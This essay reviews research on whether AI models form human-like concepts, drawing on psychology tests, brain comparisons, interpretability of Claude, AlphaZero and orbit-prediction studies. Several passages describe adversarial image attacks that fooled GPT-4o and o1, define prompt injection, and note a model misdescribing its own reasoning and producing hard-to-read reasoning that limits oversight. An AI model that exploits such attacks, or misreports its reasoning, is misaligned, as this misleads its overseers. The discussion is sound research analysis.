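In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarity between models doesn't establish what their representations are about. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in bad light. It might represent "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and be correct. Two models could both have this state and match perfectly, and the match still wouldn't show which of these concepts they share. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the model uses the state. For instance, if the model detects the bad light and delays naming the animal until it gets a clearer picture, this favours the first interpretation.

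Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that people could understand their shared concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the methods networks use to handle new cases.

The models' training data also overlap, and Koepke and colleagues say we should therefore expect the agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which could make models similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well, because a narrow system may find shortcuts that are useless for other tasks.

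Agreement among today's models is therefore better evidence about early AGIs than about arbitrary agents. Even for early AGIs, it shows only that they may resemble one another, not that they will share human concepts. If several models learned from captions in which people mistook glass for diamonds, they might all put glass and diamonds in the same category, and comparing the models would not reveal the error.

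## Do current AI models divide the world as people do?

Comparing models with people would reveal an error shared by models that learned from the same captions, such as confusing glass with diamonds. Psychologists have studied for decades how people group everyday things, and they can ask a language model many of the same questions. Researchers also compare models' internal representations with human judgements and with brain activity.

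### Which object is the odd one out?

In one common test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine.

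In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two models. Their 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion trios, so they used only the 4.7 million (0.44%) that people had already judged. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a short description of each object and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs. The researchers looked for a small set of dimensions that predicted each model's choices. One dimension might measure how closely an object is connected with food, and another how round it is. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that an earlier study had found for people.

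Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. A correlation of 0.4 is a fairly loose match, since two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16% of their variance. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and electronics. The models lacked the human dimensions for red, white and black, but had separate dimensions for narrower groups, such as livestock and headwear.

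The dimensions captured broad categories well. When the researchers used them to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories, they got 83% right with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with the human ones.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal states, because its answers don't show how it represents objects. They gave LLaMA3-70B, which was trained only to predict text, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers recorded its internal state for each description and used these states to predict human judgements.

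Simple calculations on the states put 91% of the objects in the category that people had chosen. They also ranked things along scales, such as animals by speed, and the rankings correlated above 0.5 with people's ratings on 48 of 52 scales. They were less accurate at picking the odd one out of three, matching people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect method could score only about 68%, so the calculations achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing.

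The predictions failed most often where people had relied on colour or texture. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience recovered the features of human concepts that don't involve the senses or movement, but not those that do.

People blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour, which they learn mostly by inference. They still share most concepts with sighted people, so a gap of this kind needn't make an ontology alien. But photographs may not be enough to close the gap, since Gemini was shown photographs of the objects and still had no dimension for red or black.

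A match on one test may not carry over to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways to measure similarity between objects: listing their features, judging trios and rating pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure across all three methods. When judging trios, GPT-3 produced similarities that accounted for 80% of the variance in people's. But in one comparison between two of GPT-3's own tasks, the similarities from one task accounted for less than half of the variance in those from the other. GPT-3 could therefore resemble people on a single task without having one stable set of concepts behind its answers.

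GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 are far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may well be more consistent. These results, like agreement between models, are better evidence about early AGI than about arbitrary agents. The tests with trios also cover only objects one can photograph, so they leave out promises, money and justice.

### Typical birds and efficient categories

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a dress a more typical item of clothing than a sticking plaster. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 language models represent these differences, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s.

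The researchers first ran a clustering program on each model's representations and compared the clusters with the human categories. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, and even older methods that give each word a single fixed list of numbers did about as well as modern models. A model therefore doesn't need to be very capable to learn broad human categories from text.

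The models did much worse on typicality. The study measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories tended to be the worst at matching the typicality ratings.

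How closely a model appears to match people may depend as much on the measurement as on the model. Du and colleagues compared two ways of measuring which objects a model treats as similar. For one model that handles images and text, the similarities inferred from its choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, but the distances between its representations correlated at only 0.42. For a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A model can therefore have information that simple distances between its representations don't capture. LLaMA3-70B's internal states, formed from full descriptions, also predicted people's ratings of size and speed well, which suggests that such models represent some differences within a category.

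Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more than people do. They measure compression by adding two quantities. The first is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight birds in a single group, this is zero. Two groups of four give one bit, and eight groups of one give three. The second is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Using fewer groups reduces the first quantity but usually increases the second, because each group has to cover more varied items. A low total means that the categories give few bits about individual items without grouping items that are too far apart.

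The models' clusters had a lower total than the human categories for every number of groups tested. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less efficient categories that are useful for flexible reasoning. But the formula uses distances between the models' representations, and the clustering program chooses groups to make those distances small. Human categories weren't chosen to do this, so they would probably have had a higher total even if the models represented every nuance that people do. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference between models and people than the compression result.

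### Comparing models with brains

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, which increases where neurons are active. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. In 22 of them, researchers gave the same material, such as a story or a film, to people and to a model. They then fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation to predict the activity in each small part of the brain. The model's brain score measures how closely these predictions match the recorded activity.

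One study in the review found that each doubling of a model's size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. Two others also found that larger models predicted it better. But larger models usually represent each word with more numbers, which gives the formula more inputs to predict from. Lin and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, accounted for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed.

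Training on more text may not help much either. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The review still concludes that the evidence overall supports some shared abstract structure, though neither size nor skill at predicting the next word fully explains it.

A high brain score shows that a model contains the information needed to predict brain activity and that a simple formula can extract it. The model could still have different concepts from a person's. Similarly, a shop's sales of umbrellas and sun cream might together predict the weather quite well, although neither corresponds to a meteorologist's concept of a pressure system.

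A stricter method checks whether objects with similar representations in the model also cause similar activity in the brain. Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the dimensions from human judgements did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's states also predicted activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Human similarity judgements explained more activity than the model's states did in the regions that first process what we see, which fits the model's trouble with colour and texture.

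### Concepts inside a language model

Researchers can also look for the concepts a model uses while producing an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. Other features then selected the language of the answer. This suggests that the model has a concept of smallness that is separate from any one language, as a person who speaks all three probably does.

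Its method of addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from people but had developed a different method of adding during training. A good explanation in human terms is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons in those terms. Even so, people can understand both paths, since last digits and rough estimates are human concepts too.

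*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later study from Anthropic, examined which of its representations a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in the Jacobian-space study of translation between models, the researchers found the direction of change in the internal state that most favours each word, here averaged over a thousand texts. They use the term J-space for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

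The J-space often contains a familiar concept that the model never mentions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal. The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected answer in 70% of similar two-step questions. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 peaked in that order, which is the order a person would follow when working it out step by step.

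In another test, the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the first third of the model's layers, the internal state changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. In later layers, it was close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This fits Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are distinct and don't shade into one another. Countries are an easy case, though, because they have separate names throughout the training text.

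### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states. Much of the rest seems to handle grammar and other routine processing. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions, the model still wrote fluently, judged whether sentences were acceptable and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed several unspoken steps fell to almost zero under the heaviest suppression.

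The same information can exist both inside and outside the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The part of the model that kept the text in Spanish apparently didn't depend on the representation the model used to identify the language.

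Similarly, the model could end lines of text at a suitable width without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer. Changing numbers in the same way did not affect where the model ended its lines.

These examples don't show that everything outside the J-space is alien, since people also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules and reach for a cup without knowing which muscles they are using. But the method can't show how many alien concepts a model has, because it finds only directions that correspond to words in the vocabulary, most of which are human words or parts of them. Even familiar concepts can be hard to recognize. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions for an AI in the text it reads, appears only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".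 A concept that no human language has a word for might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues did find some readouts they couldn't interpret, which could be noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something they failed to recognize.

### Texture and adversarial images

Image classifiers provide the clearest examples of concepts that match people's in ordinary cases and differ elsewhere. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, then a standard classifier, about 22%. The difference hardly matters on ordinary photographs, because an animal with an elephant's skin nearly always has an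 elephant's shape too.

Later models came much closer to people, partly because of changes in training. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest model chose the shape 87% of the time. The texture bias therefore came from particular networks and training data, not from artificial vision in general. Language models, by contrast, give texture too little weight when judging which objects are similar.

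Adversarial images have been harder to eliminate. An attacker makes one by calculating which tiny changes to a picture, such as a photo of an apple, most increase a classifier's confidence in a wrong label, such as "toaster".

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the altered pixels are meaningless noise. They altered photographs of dogs, for example, until a classifier labelled them as cats, and did the same for other categories. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, nearly every label was a mistake, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, although people don't notice them. The classifier's concept of a cat was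 accurate on real photographs partly because it used features that the human concept lacks.

Defences have improved, but the problem remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that correctly labelled about 74% of a standard set of small pictures under attack. They estimated that people would get about 90% right, rather than 100%, because some attacks change such small pictures enough to make the original label wrong.

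Large commercial models were also vulnerable in 2025. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues altered pictures so that open models would represent them like a different target picture. They then showed the altered pictures to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, whose internal workings they couldn't see. More than 90% of the time, these models described the picture in a way that matched the target. Since the attack was designed using other models, the different models must have had some of the same weaknesses. These three were vulnerable even though they were good at describing ordinary photographs, but newer models may be more resistant.

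### Ordinary cases and strong optimization

An AI that searches for whatever best fits its own version of a concept can make the same kind of error even without an attacker.

Suppose a furniture company has an AI that scores chair designs for comfort from 0 to 100. Its scores agree with people's opinions on 9,999 designs in every 10,000. The AI gives the remaining design a 99, although some odd feature, such as a seat made of thin ridges, makes it unbearable to sit on. No chair that people find comfortable scores above 95.

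If the company picks a design at random, the chance of getting one of these exceptions is 1 in 10,000. But if it has the AI generate many designs and builds the one with the highest score, it will build an exception whenever the candidates include at least one. The chance of this is about 1% with 100 candidates and about 63% with 10,000. With a million it is practically certain, because around 100 of them will be exceptions. The chance rises because the AI searches through more designs, while its concept of comfort stays the same.

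The result depends on what scores the errors get. If the exceptions had the same range of scores as other designs, the winner would be an exception only about once in 10,000 times, however many candidates there were. But adversarial images show that at least some models make errors with very high confidence, and a search will find those errors. The overall rate of agreement doesn't distinguish high-scoring errors from others, and most comparisons between models and people measure only agreement on ordinary objects. Ordinary testing could also miss the problem with the chairs, since someone who checked 1,000 random designs would have about a 90% chance of finding no exceptions.

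## What concepts do systems form without human data, or beyond human ability?

The image classifiers and language models whose concepts resemble people's learned from photographs people took and text people wrote. A system with no human examples to imitate is a better test of the claim about arbitrary agents. The best-studied one is AlphaZero. DeepMind, an AI company, gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice, and it became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself.

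### Learning chess without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who will win from a position and which moves are promising, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the network had formed the concepts that chess players use. These range from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to ones that require judgement, such as how freely the pieces can move. The paper takes many of its definitions from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people had written, and adds 116 of its own.

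For each concept, they trained a probe, a formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. Many of the probes did badly on the raw description of the board and on the untrained network, so those probes' later success must have come from what the network learned.

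AlphaZero trained for a million steps. Probes could not read many concepts well from the network until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. In an earlier and longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that from step 64,000 a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. At first, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which side had the more valuable pieces. King safety and mobility became important later. A second network with a different random starting point developed in much the same way.

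This resembles the shared outcome, because DeepMind did nothing to give the network human chess concepts. But chess is a favourable case, because its rules already divide the game into pieces and squares and define winning. AlphaZero and human players therefore had the same parts to summarize and the same goal. An agent in the open world would have to work out for itself how to divide the world into parts. The probes also can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, and they don't show that the network uses the concept to choose its moves.

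The match was also incomplete. The probes for some concepts, especially those about pawns, never worked well, although this may be because the researchers limited how many numbers each probe could use. The network's match with Stockfish's measure of threats rose early in training but fell as AlphaZero became stronger.

Some of the mismatch came from differences in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when the players are exchanging pieces, so its score for a position needn't account for an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where the prediction favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. The most useful way to judge a position therefore depended partly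 on how the program searched, even though both programs played the same game.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may have concepts that no person has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

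They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal states. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that its search had rejected. Suppose zₜ⁺ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its state at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a vector v that satisfied

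v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

Among the vectors that did, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. Such a vector measures something more present when AlphaZero plays well than when it plays a weaker line. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then discarded most candidates with two tests. The first checked whether another AI that didn't know the concept could learn it from example positions. The second checked whether the concept contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

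One position illustrates a surviving concept. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on that side of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

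The four grandmasters tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some, and then tried others. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. A move counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. These gains suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but the sample was small, and with no untaught group for comparison, practice with unusual positions could explain part of the improvement.

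It is also uncertain how new the concepts were. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, so people may already know a concept that is missing from their games. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero does not because it learned without human teachers.

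This result is closest to the shareable outcome, though the effort went into changing people's concepts rather than the AI's. AlphaZero's other concepts could still fit the unrelated outcome. The researchers had discarded every candidate concept that another AI couldn't learn from examples, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts the grandmasters would have failed to learn.

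### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In chess, a network with no human data still came to have many human concepts. A study of planetary orbits had the opposite result. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Nearly 80 years later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. The force between two bodies is

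F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would go from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. Their network, a transformer like most language models, was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained it on up to 20 billion tokens (small units of data) describing the paths of planets, until it predicted them very accurately.

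They then tested it with an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. They gave the network a small amount of further training to output the force on the planet at each point of an orbit. If the network had already learned Newton's law, it should need only a few examples to apply the law to other orbits, as a student who knew the law would.

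Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers, to the forces the network predicted. The resulting formula made no physical sense. They conclude that a network can make excellent predictions without having learned the laws that produce what it predicts. Their further analysis suggests that this network had instead developed task-specific rules of thumb that failed to generalize.

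The main objection is that the network had no need for the concept of force. A transformer can take in the whole of a planet's past path and extend the curve, much as Kepler could. Suppose instead that it received only the planet's last two positions, xₜ₋₁ and xₜ, recorded a short time Δt apart. The next position is then approximately

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where a is the planet's acceleration. By Newton's laws, this is the force divided by the planet's mass, so the network would have more reason to learn something like a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the original network failed, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases guide which model of the world it learns. If its builders can produce Newton's concepts by changing the design, the outcome for force is shareable.

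The study is also a weaker test of natural abstraction than it first appears. The force on a planet changes as the planet moves, while the shape of its orbit hardly changes and can be estimated from any long enough stretch of the path. The shape is therefore a better candidate than the force for a natural latent across time. A network that had learned the shape and nothing about forces would fail the study's test, even though it had found a concept that Kepler had.

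The network was also extremely narrow, so it could rely on the kind of shortcuts Huh and colleagues warned about. A system that also had to predict falling apples, tides and spacecraft would gain more from a single law that covers them all. An early AGI could read about Newton's law but might not use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition while using a different one, and a model could likewise recite Newton's law but predict orbits in some other way.

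### From confused concepts to alien ones

AlphaZero's match with the human measure of threats first rose and then fell as it became stronger. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew a curve of this kind in 2019 to illustrate the views of Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work inside. It shows how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable, and has four parts:

- Very simple models are easy to understand, because people can follow the whole calculation.
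- Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. They lack the capacity to represent the concepts that would fit their data, so they rely on confused ones.
- Models near human level are easier to understand again, because they have the capacity for concepts like ours.
- Beyond human level, models become steadily harder to understand as they replace human concepts with better ones.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts the rise towards human level. In its strongest form, it also predicts that for some subjects the curve won't fall afterwards, because human concepts of them are already the best available. This is more plausible for cats than for quantum physics, which people have studied for little more than a century and have no everyday experience of.

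A single neuron in an image classifier may respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, which is one sign of confused concepts. A common explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. The texture bias of older classifiers is also consistent with confusion that lessens as models grow, since later and larger ones relied much more on shape. But not every confusion has disappeared with size. Altered pictures still misled GPT-4.5 and o1 in 2025, and Shani and colleagues found that most modern language models matched human judgements of typicality less well than the much older BERT.

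The clearest recent evidence that systems near human-level ability form human-like concepts is the 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's unspoken reasoning steps often appeared as familiar words such as "spider". But the model learned from human text, so imitation might explain its concepts better than capability does. AlphaZero is better evidence that capability can produce human concepts, because it had no human play to imitate.

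There is less evidence about what happens beyond human level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers, which make the model play so well, drift towards alien representations.

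McGrath and colleagues suggested another explanation after seeing a similar drop in AlphaZero for threats and for the difference in pieces. The network might use these concepts in its early layers and then discard them, or store them in a form that a simple probe can't read. A drop between layers is therefore weaker evidence for alien concepts than a drop between a weaker model and a stronger one. AlphaZero did show a drop for threats as it got stronger, but the match with Stockfish's overall score mostly levelled off.

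Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, might also make models harder to understand. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Learning by imitation trains a model to write this reasoning as a person would, but rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep it readable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned only to predict text. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 used ordinary English words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in strange ways in its reasoning.

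Language can change without concepts changing. Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations that patients can't read, though many stand for familiar things. R1-Zero used only human languages. The strange English may be more worrying, because a reader who takes a word in its usual sense could misunderstand the reasoning without noticing. But neither study shows that reinforcement learning gave the models concepts that people couldn't learn.

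The grandmasters' improvement also suggests that the curve combines two things that can vary separately, how well an AI's concepts match existing human ones and how well people can learn them. As an AI improves, its concepts may match ours less and less, while people can still learn many of the new ones. Human discoveries are similar. A physicist from 1800 would find quantum mechanics alien, but a good student today can learn it in a few years.

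### What happens to a goal when its concepts change

An AI that starts with human concepts and then replaces them may become unable to apply its goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world. The rule refers to states or objects in the agent's model, so it may no longer be well defined if the agent adopts a new model. The agent then can't plan towards its goal until it finds a way to apply the rule again. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

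The move from classical to quantum physics could cause such a crisis. Suppose an AI that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping an atom in the left half of a box. It scores 1 when the atom is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. In classical physics, the atom has a definite position, so the score is always clear. In standard quantum mechanics, the atom has a wave function, which generally gives only the probability of finding it in each place.

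Suppose the probability of finding the atom on the left is 0.7. The AI could translate its goal in at least three ways. It could average the old scores, weighted by probability, for a score of 0.7, and would then keep trying to raise the probability. It could count the atom as being on the left whenever the probability is more than one half, for a score of 1, and would then have no reason to raise the probability above 0.51. Or it could require certainty, for a score of 0, and might then put enormous effort into removing any remaining doubt. The original goal gives no basis for choosing among these rules, because they all give the same score in every situation that classical physics allows.

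This would hardly matter for an ordinary object. The probability of finding a one-gram diamond in the left half of a safe is so close to 0 or 1 that the first two rules give practically the same score, and a version of the third that tolerated negligible doubt would too. The translations differ only in unusual situations, but an AI with a strong reason to raise its score might create those situations, just as a search for comfortable chairs can find the rare design that scores well without being comfortable.

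Some goals are harder to preserve. Suppose the AI has to guard one particular electron, which then collides with another. In classical physics, each electron follows its own path, so there is always a fact about which is which, even if nobody knows it. In quantum mechanics, all electrons are identical, and if the wave functions of two with the same spin overlap, there may be no fact about which one the AI was guarding. More careful measurement can't solve this, so the AI has to decide what to guard now or give up the goal.

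*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) compares such crises to a Christian's loss of faith. The Christian helped the poor and went to church because of what she read in the Bible. When she stops believing in God, she may find another reason to help the poor, such as common decency, but no other reason to go to church. Similarly, the goal of keeping a diamond in a safe has an obvious counterpart in quantum physics, but the goal of guarding a particular electron may not.

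Natural latents would make such crises less severe. The translation theorem guarantees that an agent could restate a goal about natural latents in any later theory that makes the same predictions. The theorem doesn't cover real discoveries that also change predictions, but many concepts survive them. People kept the concept of water when they learned that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, though the discovery let them make new predictions about it. Even when a good translation is available, the agent must choose it over others that fit its past experience equally well.

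Pärnpuu divides the problem further. Sometimes a new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when physicists found smaller particles inside atoms. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is harmless in one country is an insult in another. A goal can also turn out to have no object, like finding a sister who never existed. He argues that each kind needs its own solution, and that some will be much easier than others.

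It isn't clear how well this picture fits systems trained with rewards. Nobody writes a goal into such a system in terms of its own concepts. The reward comes from outside the system, so it stays well defined however the system models the world. But if training leads the system to pursue something in the world, such as keeping diamonds in a safe, it must have some concept it uses to recognize diamonds, and that concept can change.

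In 2016, Pärnpuu thought that ontological crises were not yet a practical problem, because programmers could correct a system by hand whenever its model changed. This works only while they can foresee or understand the change. He gives the example of a gene-analysis program that might one day learn that genes have more fundamental parts, unknown to its programmers. The programmers couldn't have written a rule in advance for restating its goal in terms of those parts.

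## Can data and training make an AI's concepts match human ones?

If programmers can't write rules in advance for restating an AI's goals, they might instead influence which concepts it forms. They can choose its training data, the format of that data and the internal structure the AI has to use. If such choices reliably produce human concepts, its ontology is shareable.

### Concepts before values

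Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI has to understand the world in human terms before anyone can give it human values. They call this concept alignment. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult might both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about whether they have. Teaching the child about fairness wouldn't help, because the child lacks the concept of volume. AI systems can get simpler concepts wrong. One image classifier learned to call a picture "wolf" when there was snow in the background, and if it had the goal of protecting wolves, it might protect snow instead.

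Rane and colleagues want people to be able to communicate with AI systems as well as they do with one another. But they use an argument of Quine's to show that fluent language doesn't guarantee shared concepts. A linguist sees a rabbit and hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and because one is present whenever the other is, the linguist can't settle which by pointing. An AI that only predicted what people say could likewise communicate well in ordinary cases without sharing their concepts. Rane and colleagues therefore call for matching the conceptual structure behind the words, and for a higher standard of proof than we apply to other people, who have bodies and experiences like ours. They propose a research programme but don't test whether training can achieve this match.

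### Training on human judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) is the best demonstration for vision. Vision models often represent the similarities between closely related things well, such as breeds of dog, but are much less systematic about broad categories. One model placed lizards closer to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds than to other animals.

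The researchers began with a large vision model, which they called the teacher, and with people's choices of the odd one out among pictures of 1,854 objects. They changed the teacher's representation x of each picture to

x′ = Wx + b,

and chose the matrix W and the vector b so that similarities between the new representations predicted people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, which preserved the fine distinctions the teacher had already learned.

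They then sorted a large collection of photographs into clusters with the teacher and made new trios, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each trio, the teacher gave every pair a probability p of being the most similar. Finally, they trained other models, the students, to give probabilities q that reduced

Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero only when teacher and student agree. The method needs few human judgements, because the teacher can label as many new trios as the researchers want.

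To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people. Guessing would match about 33% of them.

| Kind of choice | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than people because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, did about as well as the better vision models did before this training, and substantially worse than the students did after it. On these choices, training based on human judgements produced a closer match than general ability did, as one would expect in the shareable outcome.

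The training also helped the students with tasks other than answering questions about trios. When they had to learn a new category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The method has limits that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove. It gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, although whether a whale belongs with sharks or with cows depends on the purpose. It also copies human mistakes and averages over people whose concepts differ, and its trios contain only things people can photograph.

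### Showing a model several resolutions at once

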